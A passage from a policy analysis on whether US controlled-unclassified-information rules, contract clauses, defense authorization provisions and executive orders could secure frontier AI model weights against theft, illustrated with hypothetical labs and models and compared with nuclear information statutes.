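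| 4. Government testing | Not CUI, except perhaps a special version trained for the tester | CUI under the same category if the tester receives the weights; otherwise none | Possession matters, not the purpose of the test |
| 5. An agency pays for a new model | CUI if a category covers it, such as Controlled Technical Information for a military model | The same | Alder created the weights for the government |
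| 6. Fine-tuning on CUI | Original: not CUI. Fine-tuned version: probably CUI, in the category of the training data | Fine-tuned version: probably CUI | Someone with the weights may be able to recover the CUI |
| 7. Publication | Heron: not CUI. Osprey: still CUI if Alder posts it without the Army's approval | Heron: no longer qualifies. Osprey: CUI until the Army lifts the controls | A company can publish its own secrets but cannot lift an agency's controls |

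## What protection would CUI status give model weights?

Once a copy of a model's weights is CUI, its holder must follow the program's rules on storage, marking, sharing and destruction, and meet a set level of computer security. The rules could cover a government tester's copy of Heron and Alder's own copy of Osprey, the latter through Alder's contract with the Army.

### Storing, marking and sharing the weights

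The physical rules for CUI are undemanding. A holder must keep CUI in a "controlled environment", which the Code of Federal Regulations defines as any space the holder "deems" to have adequate barriers or access controls. Outside such a space, the holder must keep it under direct control or behind at least one physical barrier, so a locked desk drawer would satisfy the rule for a portable drive with Osprey on it. The holder could also mail the drive. The regulation recommends tracked delivery but does not require it, and forbids any CUI marking on the outside of the package. Armed guards brought o3's weights to Los Alamos, a precaution far beyond what the CUI rules require.

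Every page of a CUI document needs a banner reading "CUI" or "CONTROLLED", and the first page must name the agency that designated the information as CUI. A file of weights has no pages, but the regulation allows another form of notice when the nature of the information makes ordinary marking impractical. A warning screen that appears when someone logs in to the server would qualify.

People do not need a security clearance to receive CUI. The sender must reasonably expect that recipients are authorized, have a lawful government purpose and have "a basic understanding of how to handle" it. Holders should "encourage" access to CUI Basic when it meets the program's conditions. This suits a program that grew out of officials' failure to share information, but each additional copy of model weights is another that could be stolen.

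An agency can use an approved marking to restrict who may receive CUI. The most useful one for weights is probably "DL ONLY". The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the DoD’s Implementation and Oversight of the Controlled Unclassified Information* (2023) explains that this marking limits a file to the people and organizations on an attached list. Only the designating agency may add such a marking, so Alder would have to ask the Army to put one on Osprey.

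If the authorizing law specifies a destruction method, an agency must use it when deleting the weights. Otherwise, the agency can follow NIST's guidance on wiping storage media or use any method approved for classified information. For a large model, this means wiping every server that stores a copy.

### NIST SP 800-171 and the "moderate" ceiling

Alder's own servers would have to meet NIST SP 800-171, not the standards for government systems. Revision 2, the version that defense contracts use, has 110 requirements. These include restricting who has access, requiring more than a password to log in, encrypting CUI when transmitting it, keeping logs, and monitoring traffic at the edge of the company's network.

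Section 2002.14 rates CUI Basic at "no less than the moderate confidentiality impact level", on a federal scale of low, moderate and high. An agency can exceed this minimum on its own systems, so the government's testing center, CAISI, could protect its copy of Heron at the high level without anyone else's consent.

When an agency gives CUI Basic to an outside party, it may not require controls stronger than the moderate level unless that party accepts them in an agreement. It also may not treat the party's computers as its own. Because of the limit on controls, a company that works for ten agencies does not have to meet ten different standards.

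An authorizing law can prescribe stricter safeguards than those for CUI Basic, as the rules for some nuclear and chemical information do, but CUI Specified status does not guarantee them. Osprey, for example, would be CUI Specified as Controlled Technical Information, yet the defense contract clause behind that category relies on NIST SP 800-171, the same standard used to protect CUI Basic.

If the Army wanted more protection for Osprey, it would have to negotiate for it. Alder would have a reason to agree, since it wants the contract.

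### Is "moderate" enough for model weights?

The scale comes from FIPS 199, a standard that NIST published in 2004. It rates information by the harm that could be expected if someone obtained it without permission:

- **Low:** limited harm to the organization's operations, its assets or individuals.
- **Moderate:** serious harm. The organization can still do its main work, but much less effectively, or it loses a significant amount of money, or people suffer significant harm short of death or life-threatening injury.
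- **High:** severe or catastrophic harm. The organization can no longer do some of its main work, or it suffers a major financial loss, or people die or suffer life-threatening injuries.

If a thief copied Heron from CAISI, the effect on CAISI's operations would be small because its own copy would still work. CAISI would also lose little money, although Alder might lose a great deal. The FIPS 199 rating depends on harm to "the organization", so an official who read the standard narrowly could leave out Alder's loss and choose a low or moderate rating.

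Harm to individuals is the better argument for a high rating. If Heron were very good at finding and exploiting software flaws, a thief could use it to attack hospitals or water systems, and people could die. The Commerce Department restricted the export of Anthropic's models in June 2026 because it feared that foreign military intelligence would use them.

For the theft to lead to a death, the thief would need suitable chips, a target and a successful attack. The theft would also make little difference if anyone could download an open-weight model that was nearly as capable. The right rating therefore depends on the model and may fall over time. A model that forecasts rain might rate low and an ordinary office assistant moderate, but the most capable closed-weight models seem to deserve a high rating for as long as they are well ahead of any open-weight model.

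The government already protects some dangerous information at the moderate level, including Controlled Technical Information such as drawings for manufacturing weapons. This is a weak precedent for model weights, because stolen weights are a finished product, while a thief with one drawing still has to build the weapon, which may take a factory and many other drawings.

NIST does not consider SP 800-171 sufficient against the most capable attackers, so it wrote a supplement, SP 800-172, to protect CUI in critical programs from "advanced persistent threats". These are skilled, well-funded attackers, often working for governments, who may stay inside a network for months. An agency can require measures from the supplement by agreement.

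*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report, describes much stronger protection. The highest of its five security levels is meant to stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states. RAND pictured such an operation as roughly a thousand experts working for years with up to a billion dollars. The report recommends keeping the weights on a small number of closely monitored systems and using hardware that keeps them encrypted even while the model is running. SP 800-171 requires neither measure, and the CUI program's preference for sharing works against limiting the weights to a few systems.

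SP 800-171 would still stop many cheaper attacks. For example, a criminal who had bought an employee's password would probably fail if the login also required a physical key. But a company could meet all 110 requirements and remain an easy target for a major intelligence service.

### What the label leaves out

The CUI program has no general penalty for misuse, so an agency may discipline an employee who misuses CUI only if another rule already gives it that power. Agreements with outsiders must state that misuse is subject to penalties in "applicable laws", but this offers little protection when no such law applies.

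In practice, the main threat to a careless contractor is the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover money from companies that make false claims for payment. Hive Systems' *Update on the CMMC Pause*, a blog post by a cybersecurity firm, cites settlements of $4.6 million with the defense contractor MORSE Corp and $875,000 with the Georgia Tech Research Corporation. Contractors in such cases are liable for falsely certifying their security, whether or not anyone breaks in. If Alder admitted to the Army that its security was weak and a thief then stole Osprey, Alder might not be liable under the act.

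The CUI label does not affect whistleblower protections or requests under the Freedom of Information Act. An official could not use the marking to silence an employee who had a legal right to report a dangerous flaw in Osprey. Agencies may also give CUI to Congress or a court without a written agreement on how to protect it.

Access to CUI doesn't require a security clearance, which matters most for theft by insiders. Under SP 800-171, a company must screen people before giving them access to systems that hold CUI, but the company does the screening itself. A clearance involves a government investigation, which is more likely to find a candidate's ties to a foreign intelligence service.

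### The duties in the proposed purchasing rule

The purchasing rule the FAR Council proposed in June 2026 would extend CUI security duties from defense contractors to contractors for civilian agencies. According to Mayer Brown's *FAR Council Proposes Revised CUI Safeguarding and Incident-Reporting Framework* (2026), the rule would apply even to contracts for commercial products and services, except off-the-shelf items. Alder might be able to use that exception for a standard version of Heron, but not for Osprey.

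The form listing a contract's CUI would also state whether it would be kept in a federally controlled facility, what the contractor had to mark, and whether measures from SP 800-172 applied. This could work well for weights, because an agency could name a particular file and require stronger security for it before the company signed.

Contractors' systems would have to meet Revision 3 of SP 800-171, which NIST published in May 2024. It adds requirements, such as keeping a software inventory, and groups them all into 17 families instead of 14. A company that fell short could still bid if it disclosed the gaps and submitted a plan for closing them. The CUI program's governing regulation still incorporates the original 2015 edition, so three versions of the standard are now in use.

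A contractor would have to report a "CUI incident" within 72 hours of discovering it. The January 2025 version also covered suspected incidents, which the new definition leaves out. The change could matter for weights, since a company may only suspect that someone copied them. However, unauthorized access to the system that holds the CUI would count as an incident by itself. If Alder found an intruder on Osprey's server, it would have to report the break-in without waiting for proof that the intruder had taken the file. It would then have to work out which CUI the intruder could have reached, and preserve images of the affected machines for at least 90 days.

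Starks (2026) reports that the Aerospace Industries Association asked for a reporting deadline of 30 days instead of 72 hours. The group argued that the shorter deadline would be difficult and costly to meet, which may be true for a leaked parts list. For stolen model weights, a 30-day deadline would give the thief most of a month to use the model before the government knew about the theft.

The proposal specifies no penalties for breaking these rules, and the FAR Council removed earlier language that made contractors liable for CUI incidents. An agency could still end the contract or bar the company from future ones. Lawyers told Starks in October that the rule could be final by the end of 2026, and probably would be before President Trump's term ends.

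### The suspension of outside certification

For years defense contractors have mostly assessed their own compliance with SP 800-171. The Pentagon created the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) program to check their claims. Its first phase, which began in November 2025, still relied on self-assessment. In the second phase, due to start on November 10, 2026, many contractors would have needed a certificate from an outside assessor.

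On July 13, 2026, the Pentagon suspended the second phase of CMMC. Its chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, wrote that the program was "structurally incompatible" with the need to bring in new suppliers quickly, because of its cost and a shortage of assessors. By late 2025 there were only 92 approved assessment organizations and 633 certified assessors, according to *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base*, by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank.

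The suspension also covers the program's top level, as Troutman Pepper Locke's *Years in the Making, Suspended in a Day* (2026) points out. Government inspectors would have done the assessments at that level, including checks of some of the measures in SP 800-172. That level was the part of the program best suited to protecting a file that foreign governments want to steal.

Contractors still have to meet SP 800-171 and report incidents. The Pentagon says it will enforce the standard through self-assessments and "select government-led assessments", so an AI company with a defense contract could go years without an inspection.

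Harper's *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform* (2026) reports that Davies received more than 1,100 responses to a request for comments and said that over half favored the pause. But the responses do not clearly support the Pentagon's reasons for the pause. According to Hive Systems' *CMMC Pause*, which summarizes reporting by Federal News Network, internal summaries of 997 responses suggest that much of the expense came from meeting the security standard itself. Companies mentioned software licenses, specialized systems and uncertainty about what they had to protect. Defense contractors would have to pay most of these costs with or without an outside assessor.

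Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported that by late October the Pentagon's task force had outlined several short- and medium-term options, including a narrower restart of outside certification, clearer marking of CUI and a move to Revision 3. The Pentagon had not adopted any of them or set a new date.

### How well the Pentagon follows its own rules

The Defense Department has often failed to mark CUI correctly. In a 2023 audit, the DoD Office of Inspector General examined 300 documents containing CUI and found that 46 percent lacked the required headers and footers and 48 percent lacked the block identifying who designated the CUI. Of 31 emails, 27 lacked headers and footers. Among 372 staff members, 23 percent had no current training certificate.

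The auditors did not use a statistical sample, and three of the nine organizations whose documents they checked accounted for 109 of the 139 documents without headers and footers. Officials at all three said part of the problem was software or templates that still inserted the old label "For Official Use Only". At the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, only one document in 43 lacked the headers and footers. The auditors also found that contractors generally marked their documents properly.

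Three years later, the DoD Office of Inspector General's *DoD Policy and Training on Dissemination Controls for Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI)* (2026) reviewed documents from four earlier evaluations related to military aid to Ukraine. It sorted them into 40 types and found that 28, or 70 percent, had no designation block or carried the old label. The department's own organizations had reported far fewer errors, with the block missing from 9 percent of documents in 2023 and 11 percent in 2024.

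The inspectors also found that sharing was restricted too much. All 12 types of document that did have the block carried an extra limit on sharing, and eight of them were restricted to federal employees or to federal employees and contractors. Read literally, those limits exclude Congress. The inspectors thought confusing guidance had led staff to choose them by default.

These marking errors are weak evidence about how well the program would protect weights. An office produces thousands of emails, but a model has only a few important files, which an official could mark once.

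Failures in computer security are more worrying. In 2022 the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, found that the department's CUI systems did not fully comply with any of four major sets of cybersecurity requirements, according to Nextgov's *GAO* (2022). The gaps could be small or large, and the finding is more than four years old. Even so, a company asked to hand over its weights could reasonably ask how secure the receiving system was.

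### Could CUI be a workable middle tier?

The best case for CUI is that the alternatives are worse. Without the label or some other legal duty, a contractor decides for itself how well to protect weights. If the weights were classified, everyone who worked with them would need a clearance, and the company could not run them on ordinary commercial servers. CUI gives a contractor a known security standard, a duty to pass it on to subcontractors and a deadline for reporting breaches, while letting its engineers keep working in their usual offices. Thousands of defense suppliers already work under such rules. Katie Arrington, a former Pentagon chief information officer, wants to keep the CMMC certification program and improve it, and argues in *CMMC Works. Now let's sharpen it* (2026) that this is no time to loosen the standard.

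Critics can reply that the program was built for documents and ordinary contractors. A document can stay in a locked cabinet until someone needs it, but when a model is in use, its weights are in the memory of many chips at once while it answers questions from outside users, and engineers need access to the weights to improve them. Davies, who said that "compliance doesn't equal security", made a similar complaint about manufacturing, saying the certification program concentrated on federal data and did nothing to help a factory keep its production line running through an attack.

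Model weights are also a more concentrated target than an aircraft design. A foreign intelligence service that wants the design may have to steal thousands of files from dozens of suppliers, so reasonable security at each supplier slows it down. To get the weights, it needs only one file from one company, and it can assign its best people to stealing it.

The case for CUI seems stronger for most models that the government buys or commissions, because few states would spend much to steal an office-assistant model. For the most capable models, the critics are right about the standard requirements, but the program also allows stronger protection. An agency can protect its own copy at the high level, and it can write measures from SP 800-172 into a contract for a model like Osprey. While the certification program's top level is suspended, checking that the company has carried out those measures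 depends on the Pentagon choosing it for one of its own assessments.

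## Could the executive branch create a category for model weights on its own?

If no existing CUI category suits the model weights an agency holds, the agency can propose a new one without going to Congress. The procedure is simple, but the proposal must be based on an authorizing law, regulation or government-wide policy, and no published one deals with model weights in general.

### How a category gets into the Registry

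If the CUI Registry does not already list the authority an agency proposes to use, the agency's senior CUI official first sends that authority to ISOO. Under 32 CFR § 2002.8, the official must also coordinate with ISOO on any proposed law or policy that would create a category. ISOO should therefore learn of a draft policy on model weights before anyone signs it.

ISOO then consults the agencies that the category would affect. Section 4(f) of Executive Order 13556 also requires it to consult private companies and the public about approving categories, so AI developers could expect some say. The order sets no formal comment period or deadline beyond requiring ISOO to act "in a timely manner". The category takes effect when ISOO publishes it in the Registry.

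ISOO cannot refuse a category just because it thinks the label would do little good. Section 4(a) of the order, as printed in the Federal Register, forbids it to reject unclassified information that already meets the legal test. ISOO may choose the markings and resolve overlaps between categories, which probably lets it respond that an existing category already covers the information. But section 4(a) does not help an agency that has no authority to cite.

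An agency that disagrees with ISOO can appeal to the president through the director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office. Either side can also ask the attorney general to interpret the order. An administration determined to have the category would therefore win most disputes about what the order means. The president could also avoid most of these disputes by having the missing policy written.

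### A sample entry

A Registry entry for the weights of the most capable models might look like this:

| Part of the entry | Draft |
|---|---|
| Category | Frontier Model Weights |
| Description | The trained numerical parameters of a "covered frontier model" under Executive Order 14409, if the developer has not made them public, including any compressed, encrypted or fine-tuned copy from which someone could reconstruct them |
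| Authorizing law | *None yet* |
| Basic or Specified | Basic if the authority only tells agencies to protect the weights, Specified if it also tells them how |
| Marking | "CUI" if Basic; "CUI//SP-FMW" if Specified |

The description borrows its term from Order 14409, under which the National Security Agency (NSA) judges models by their hacking abilities. DARPA's guide for its DICE program uses a simpler test, 10²⁶ training operations. Anyone who knows how a company trained a model can apply DARPA's test, but it measures computation rather than danger, and a later model may do more with less computation. The NSA's test measures danger more directly, but it relies on a classified benchmark, so an official with a file of weights might have to ask the NSA whether the category covered it.

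Neither description matters much while the third line is empty. There are a few candidates for it, and each falls short.

The Trade Secrets Act requires officials to keep a company's secret weights confidential, but it already supports the category General Proprietary Business Information. A new category based on the Act would mostly cover the same files under a new name. It would also leave out weights that are not a company's secret, such as those of a model that the Army paid for and may share with other firms.

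Export controls are a weaker candidate because they mainly restrict companies and because the Commerce Department does not enforce its one list entry for model weights.

Order 14409 itself comes closer, because an agency could argue that the order's call for "appropriate" confidentiality and cybersecurity terms is a government-wide policy requiring protection. But the order only tells agencies to design a framework containing protections, not to protect a particular kind of file. The framework may well require that, but the administration has not published it. If ISOO cited a document that nobody outside the government could read, it would bring back the hidden policies that Order 13556 criticized.

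### Could a memorandum or a regulation fill the gap?

OMB could probably supply the authority for a category by issuing a memorandum to all agencies. Order 13556 allows a government-wide policy to serve as that authority, and ISOO has accepted memoranda before. One existing category cites OMB's memorandum M-24-04, and General Critical Infrastructure Information is based on a presidential memorandum.

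Under § 2002.4(nn), the memorandum would have to require agencies to control a describable type of information. It could do so by telling them to keep the unpublished weights of covered frontier models on high-security systems, give access only to named staff, and get the developer's consent before sharing the file. A memorandum that merely let agency heads protect whatever AI files they judged sensitive would fail, because general discretion cannot support a designation.

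The text of the order allows the White House to write a policy in order to justify a label. This is somewhat circular, and it means the need for an authorizing law restrains the White House very little. The only remaining limits are that the policy has to apply across the government and the Registry has to cite it publicly.

A memorandum could also prescribe safeguards stricter than SP 800-171. The category would then be CUI Specified, and a contractor that stored the testing center's copy of Alder's model Heron might have to meet those safeguards under its contract. However, the next administration could withdraw the memorandum by issuing another.

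A regulation would last longer than a memorandum but take longer to issue, since agencies usually publish a draft and invite comments first. The order does not require regulations to be government-wide, and Controlled Technical Information already depends on a clause in the Defense Department's purchasing rules. The Commerce Department might write a regulation on how its testing center stores, shares and deletes the weights that developers submit. The department would need authority from Congress to write the rule. Department heads have long had statutory authority to make rules about the custody of their own records, but it does not cover files on Alder's servers.

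### What the new category would cover

If ISOO published the sample entry, supported by a sufficient OMB memorandum, the testing center would move its copy of Heron from General Proprietary Business Information to Frontier Model Weights and change the marking. Alder's original would stay outside the CUI program, because a new Registry entry does not change the government-connection rule.

If Alder had a more capable model that it had not shown to anyone, the new category would not cover any copy of it, even though that might be the model a foreign intelligence service wanted most.

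### Could the president amend the order?

The president could try to remove this limit by changing the definition of CUI. That would require changing both Order 13556, which refers to unclassified information "throughout the executive branch", and ISOO's regulation, which contains the exclusion for private information. A new definition might include the weights of any covered frontier model in the United States, whoever holds them.

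The label would then apply to Alder's original, but Alder would still have no duty to act on it. Order 13556 gives instructions to agencies. It cites only the president's general authority under the Constitution and the laws, and names no statute that would let the president regulate private companies. An amendment would have the same weakness unless it relied on a statute that gave the president more authority.

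An executive order can bind private companies only if Congress has delegated that power, as it has for economic sanctions, or the Constitution itself grants it. In 1952, during the Korean War, President Harry Truman ordered the government to take over the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled against him because neither a statute nor the Constitution authorized the seizure. A rule on how companies must store their model weights would be much milder than seizing steel mills, but it would also need authority from a statute or the Constitution.

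A wider definition of CUI might have some effect on companies that have already agreed to protect it. An official could tell a defense contractor that its own weights now fell under the CUI terms in its contract. The contractor would have a good argument that it agreed to protect information connected with its government work, and that the president cannot expand the contract by redefining a word in it. The government would do better to negotiate a new contract term.

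### The contract route

An agency that wants Alder to protect its original weights can require this in a contract without calling the weights CUI. Section 2002.1(c) stops agencies from inventing their own controls for unclassified information in the executive branch, but Alder's original weights are not there. The Army could make good security for Heron's weights a condition of buying access to Heron, and Alder could accept that condition or lose the sale.

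In Section 1513 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026, which became law on December 18, 2025, Congress ordered the secretary of defense to develop a framework of cybersecurity and physical security standards for AI. The secretary must then change the department's purchasing rules, or take similar action, to require contractors to follow the framework.

According to *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), an entry in AGORA's database of AI laws, the section covers any AI system "acquired by" the department and the components involved in developing and deploying it. The listed components include "numerical parameters (including model weights)", source code, training data and training methods. The duties fall on companies that develop, deploy, store or host such a system under an agreement with the department.

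This wording may cover files that the CUI rules leave out. If the Army buys access to Heron over the internet, Alder's weights do not become CUI. Under section 1513, though, the Army has arguably acquired Heron, since purchasing law uses "acquire" for services as well as goods. The weights are a component of Heron, and Alder hosts them under a defense contract.

The broad reading seems better because the section requires security to be proportional to the national security risk of the technology "being stolen or tampered with", which makes little sense if a contractor may leave the weights unguarded. Alder could reply that the Army acquired answers, not a system. It could add that the framework is supposed to reduce risks to the department "from the use of" AI, and that stealing a copy does not stop the Army from using Heron. The department will have to settle the point when it writes the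 contract rules.

The standard of protection would probably be higher too. Section 1513 focuses on harm to national security or foreign policy, while the CUI program's "moderate" level is based mainly on harm to the organization that loses the information. Section 1513 also requires the department to prioritize the most capable AI systems, and the strictest tier must offer protection similar to that of national security systems, the government computers used for work such as intelligence, military command and handling classified information.

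The section also requires the secretary to weigh the benefits of security against the downside of slowing AI development, and to tailor the rules narrowly to what each contractor does. A company that only hosts a finished model may face different rules from the one that trained it.

The framework could eventually also fill the empty line in the sample Registry entry. If the department wrote a contract clause requiring protection for model weights, ISOO could treat the clause as an authorizing regulation, as it did with the clause behind Controlled Technical Information. The category would cover only models that the department acquires. Section 1513 does not mention CUI. It directs the department to create controls, and agencies cannot apply them to a file until the department writes its rules.

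Congress set no deadline in section 1513 for the framework or the contract rules. The department only had to update the congressional defense committees within 180 days. Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026), a law firm's alert to clients, puts that deadline at June 16, 2026. The section does not require the update to be published, so outsiders have little to judge progress by. In April, the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) described the section only as a direction to develop requirements.

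Crowell & Moring cite the CMMC certification program for defense contractors as a discouraging precedent. It began with a provision in the fiscal 2020 defense authorization act, and the Pentagon finished the rules in the autumn of 2025. At that pace, contractors would not see the AI rules until the early 2030s.

The Pentagon's suspension of outside certification in July 2026 makes a delay more likely. Section 1513 requires the department to build the AI framework, as far as feasible, as an extension of its existing frameworks, including CMMC. The department could still write AI rules that don't require outside assessors, but it would be adding a demanding tier to a program it had just called too expensive for its suppliers.

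Congress could speed things up in the defense act for fiscal 2027. By mid-October 2026, the full House had passed its version and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved another (Cooper and Burke 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). A House subcommittee's draft from May, in the House Armed Services Committee's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, would create a program for reporting AI incidents and a framework for deploying new models quickly. None of its section summaries mentions a change to last year's section 1513. (The draft's own section 1513 is a different provision, on autonomous weapons.) The draft predates the House vote, so it is only a rough guide to the final act. A separate bill, S. 4656, would count the theft of model weights as an incident for contractors that supply frontier models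 to the department.

Section 1513 imposes no duties on a lab without a defense contract, and a lab with one may have no duties for models it has not sold to the department. Alder's unreleased successor to Heron would again be left out, unless the department wrote its rules to cover every system where a contractor stores model weights.

The government can also lose a supplier. It has been fighting in court to designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk", according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. If the Pentagon will not buy from a company, it cannot use contracts to improve that company's security.

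On the other hand, Crowell & Moring expect the rules to influence security standards across the industry, beyond defense work. This seems plausible for weights in particular, because a company that sells the same model to the Army and the public has little reason to secure only one copy of the weights.

### Order 14409 and the unpublished framework

Contracts give the government leverage over companies that want its money. The administration has also tried to work with AI developers whether or not they sell to the government, mainly through Executive Order 14409.

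The order's stated policy is to protect American intellectual property from theft by adversaries, but its practical instructions mostly concern securing the government's own computers and testing what new models can do. Nothing in the White House text requires a developer to secure its own copy of a model, and under section 3(c), nothing in that part of the order authorizes mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models.

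The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that a voluntary system leaves gaps if major developers decline to take part. It also warns that federal systems holding sensitive details about many models could become a target for attackers. That risk would be worse if several developers handed over weights, since a thief who broke into one federal system might get multiple companies' models.

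Some critics doubt that the arrangement is voluntary. Conner, who has written about the unpublished framework for the online journal Lawfare, argues in the Center for American Progress article that the administration has built a licensing system in practice. The center is a left-leaning think tank that frequently criticizes Trump. The argument depends on the order of events. On June 12, ten days after the president signed an order disclaiming any licensing requirement, the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's two new models. On June 26, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, saying the government had asked it to do so. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had cleared the model for a broad launch.

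The evidence for pressure is good. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the limited release "bad news", which suggests it was not the company's own idea. The evidence for a standing system is weaker, since it consists of one company that the government restricted and another that went along with a request two weeks later. Without the text of the framework, outsiders cannot tell whether a developer that refused would face any consequence. The Center for American Progress accepts that another administration might legitimately have restricted Anthropic's models too, and objects mainly to the secrecy and the lack of congressional authority.

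This pressure affects who may use a model and when, but it does not require the company to secure the weights. A company can delay a launch for a month while keeping the weights on a poorly guarded server. Officials could use the same leverage to get security promises, as they may have done with Anthropic in June. But when a promise is private, other labs do not know what standard to aim for, and outsiders cannot check whether the company kept its word. If the company broke its promise, the government would have to threaten another restriction, which a court might strike down.

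Members of Congress have made a similar complaint. In *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, Tucker (2026) reported in August that they were calling the administration's approach "ad-hoc" while officials and companies worked on safety measures in secret.

### Help for labs that want it

On June 5, 2026, three days after Order 14409, Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum-11, which deals more directly with lab security. Most of the memorandum is about speeding up the use of AI in military and intelligence work, but it also directs agencies to protect the most advanced models and their data centers from foreign adversaries, as GovExec's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) reported.

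The memorandum gave the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies 120 days, or until early October, to form partnerships with "willing" companies. According to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*, the agencies can offer threat intelligence, joint exercises in which friendly experts try to break in, help vetting staff, joint research, and better physical and computer security for data centers.

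Some of this would protect a company's weights better than CUI status could. The agencies have intelligence files that a company cannot see when it screens its own engineers, and they may know which labs a foreign service is trying to get into and how. The partnerships do not depend on who owns the weights or whom the company made them for, so they can cover Alder's original model and even its unreleased ones.

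White House officials were also required to write a plan for computing resources that includes commissioning high-security AI facilities. If Alder stored Heron in an agency-run facility, the agency would possess that copy and could designate it as CUI, though the facility's security would probably protect the weights better than the CUI marking would.

This approach is weak because it depends on labs being willing to take part. Alder has good reason to accept free security help, because its investors would lose a great deal if someone stole Heron. But the measures that work best against a foreign government, such as keeping weights on a few closely watched machines and limiting which engineers can use them, slow research. A lab that adopts them may fall behind a competitor that does not. The president can offer to pay some of the cost, but cannot make the competitor take part.

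Several writers want the government to go further. In March 2025, CNAS, a Washington think tank, recommended that the administration work with companies to raise security requirements for AI labs and data centers, alongside tighter controls on chip exports (CNAS (2025)). *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, argues for protecting unreleased models, whose files section 1513 is most likely to miss. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argue in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* that the federal government should take responsibility for the labs' security as a matter of national defense instead of leaving it to each company's business judgment.

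The president could act on much of that view without Congress. Agencies can share intelligence, vet staff, open secure facilities, and refuse to buy from labs with weak security. They can also publish a standard and say which companies meet it. That standard could build on guidance that Congress has already told the NSA to write, in section 6601 of the fiscal 2026 defense act, on defending AI against theft by foreign governments.

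Publishing the standard would help even if the government had no legal power over a lab. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026), which proposes ways to strengthen Order 14409, argues that people should not have to accept high-stakes AI outputs on faith in the institutions behind them. They should not have to take a lab's word that its weights are safe, either. With a public standard and an outside inspector, customers, insurers and investors could penalize a lab that fell short. But a lab that was rich enough to ignore all of them and did not want federal contracts could still decline.

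## Which laws already control sensitive information that private companies create?

Congress can require a company to protect information without the company's consent, and it has done so several times. Nuclear plants, airlines and chemical makers have all had to guard information that their employees wrote on company computers. The statutes that imposed these duties are older than the CUI program. Unlike those statutes, the Protected Critical Infrastructure Information program covers only information that companies choose to submit.

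### Security plans at nuclear plants

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses civilian reactors. Under the Atomic Energy Act, it can restrict information only where a law gives it that power. In June 1980, Congress gave it power over "safeguards information" in a provision now codified at 42 U.S.C. § 2167.

Safeguards information details how a particular license holder or applicant protects its nuclear material and vital equipment, through measures such as guard procedures, alarms and uranium accounting. It qualifies only if disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause significant harm to public health, safety or national security by making theft or sabotage significantly more likely. A guard patrol schedule would probably qualify, but a statement that a plant has armed guards would be too vague.

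The NRC's rule, *Protection of Safeguards Information* in the eCFR, binds each licensee, applicant "or other person who produces, receives, or acquires" Safeguards Information. A plant must therefore protect its security plan from the time its staff write it, even if the NRC never has a copy. A consultant who helps write the plan has the same duty.

Under the access rules that FindLaw reproduces, people may see the information only if they need it for their work, have passed an FBI criminal history check, and seem trustworthy after a background check. The company pays for the FBI check. It must keep unattended documents in a locked security container, and it may process the information only on computers that are not connected to a network that unauthorized people can use.

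The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Adjustment of Civil Penalties for Inflation for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026) sets the maximum civil penalty at $372,240 per violation, per day. Willful violations are also crimes. The U.S. Code's *Violation of sections* sets a maximum of two years in prison and a $5,000 fine, or 20 years and $20,000 if the violator meant to injure the United States or help a foreign nation. The statute does not compensate companies for the cost of compliance.

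Congress also required the NRC to apply only the minimum restrictions needed. Each time the commission issues a rule or order under this power, it must send Congress a report that justifies its choice and describes the alternatives. It may not use the law to withhold information from the responsible committees of Congress, and a court can review its decision that the law covers particular information.

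### Unclassified information about nuclear weapons

In December 1981 Congress gave the secretary of energy a similar power over what became known as Unclassified Controlled Nuclear Information (UCNI). Section 2168 of the U.S. Code covers the design of nuclear facilities, their security measures, and formerly classified weapon designs. In 1983 Congress limited the section to information about the government's nuclear defense programs. The test for harm resembles the one for safeguards information, but it also includes the risk that disclosure would help someone build a nuclear weapon illegally.

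The Energy Department's rule, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Identification and Protection of Unclassified Controlled Nuclear Information* (2022), limits UCNI to "Government information", meaning that the government owns it, controls it, produced it or had someone produce it. Ordinary classification has a similar limit. The rule is narrower than Section 2168, which seems to cover information that private companies create for themselves because it penalizes "any person" who breaks the rules and does not mention who must own the information. Under the Energy Department's rule, a company that designed uranium enrichment equipment without government technology would have no UCNI to protect, although a much stricter law, discussed below, might apply to the design.

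The rule does bind private companies that receive UCNI, such as weapons contractors, and even people who gain access without permission. Holders may share it only with people who need it for government-authorized work, and they must keep it locked up and encrypt it when sending it electronically. Foreign employees of government contractors can qualify for access. A document that is widely available, such as in a public library or through an ordinary internet search, cannot be controlled as UCNI.

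If a person's "act or omission" creates a risk that UCNI will be lost or compromised, the secretary can order that person to correct the problem before any leak occurs, even if the person has not broken a specific rule. Ignoring the order can lead to a fine. The Department of Energy's *Inflation Adjustment of Civil Monetary Penalties* (2024) set the maximum at $337,966 per violation for 2025. In *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026*, the White House budget office told agencies to keep using the 2025 amounts. The criminal penalties are the same as for safeguards information, and the statute again provides no compensation.

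### Airports, ports and chemical plants

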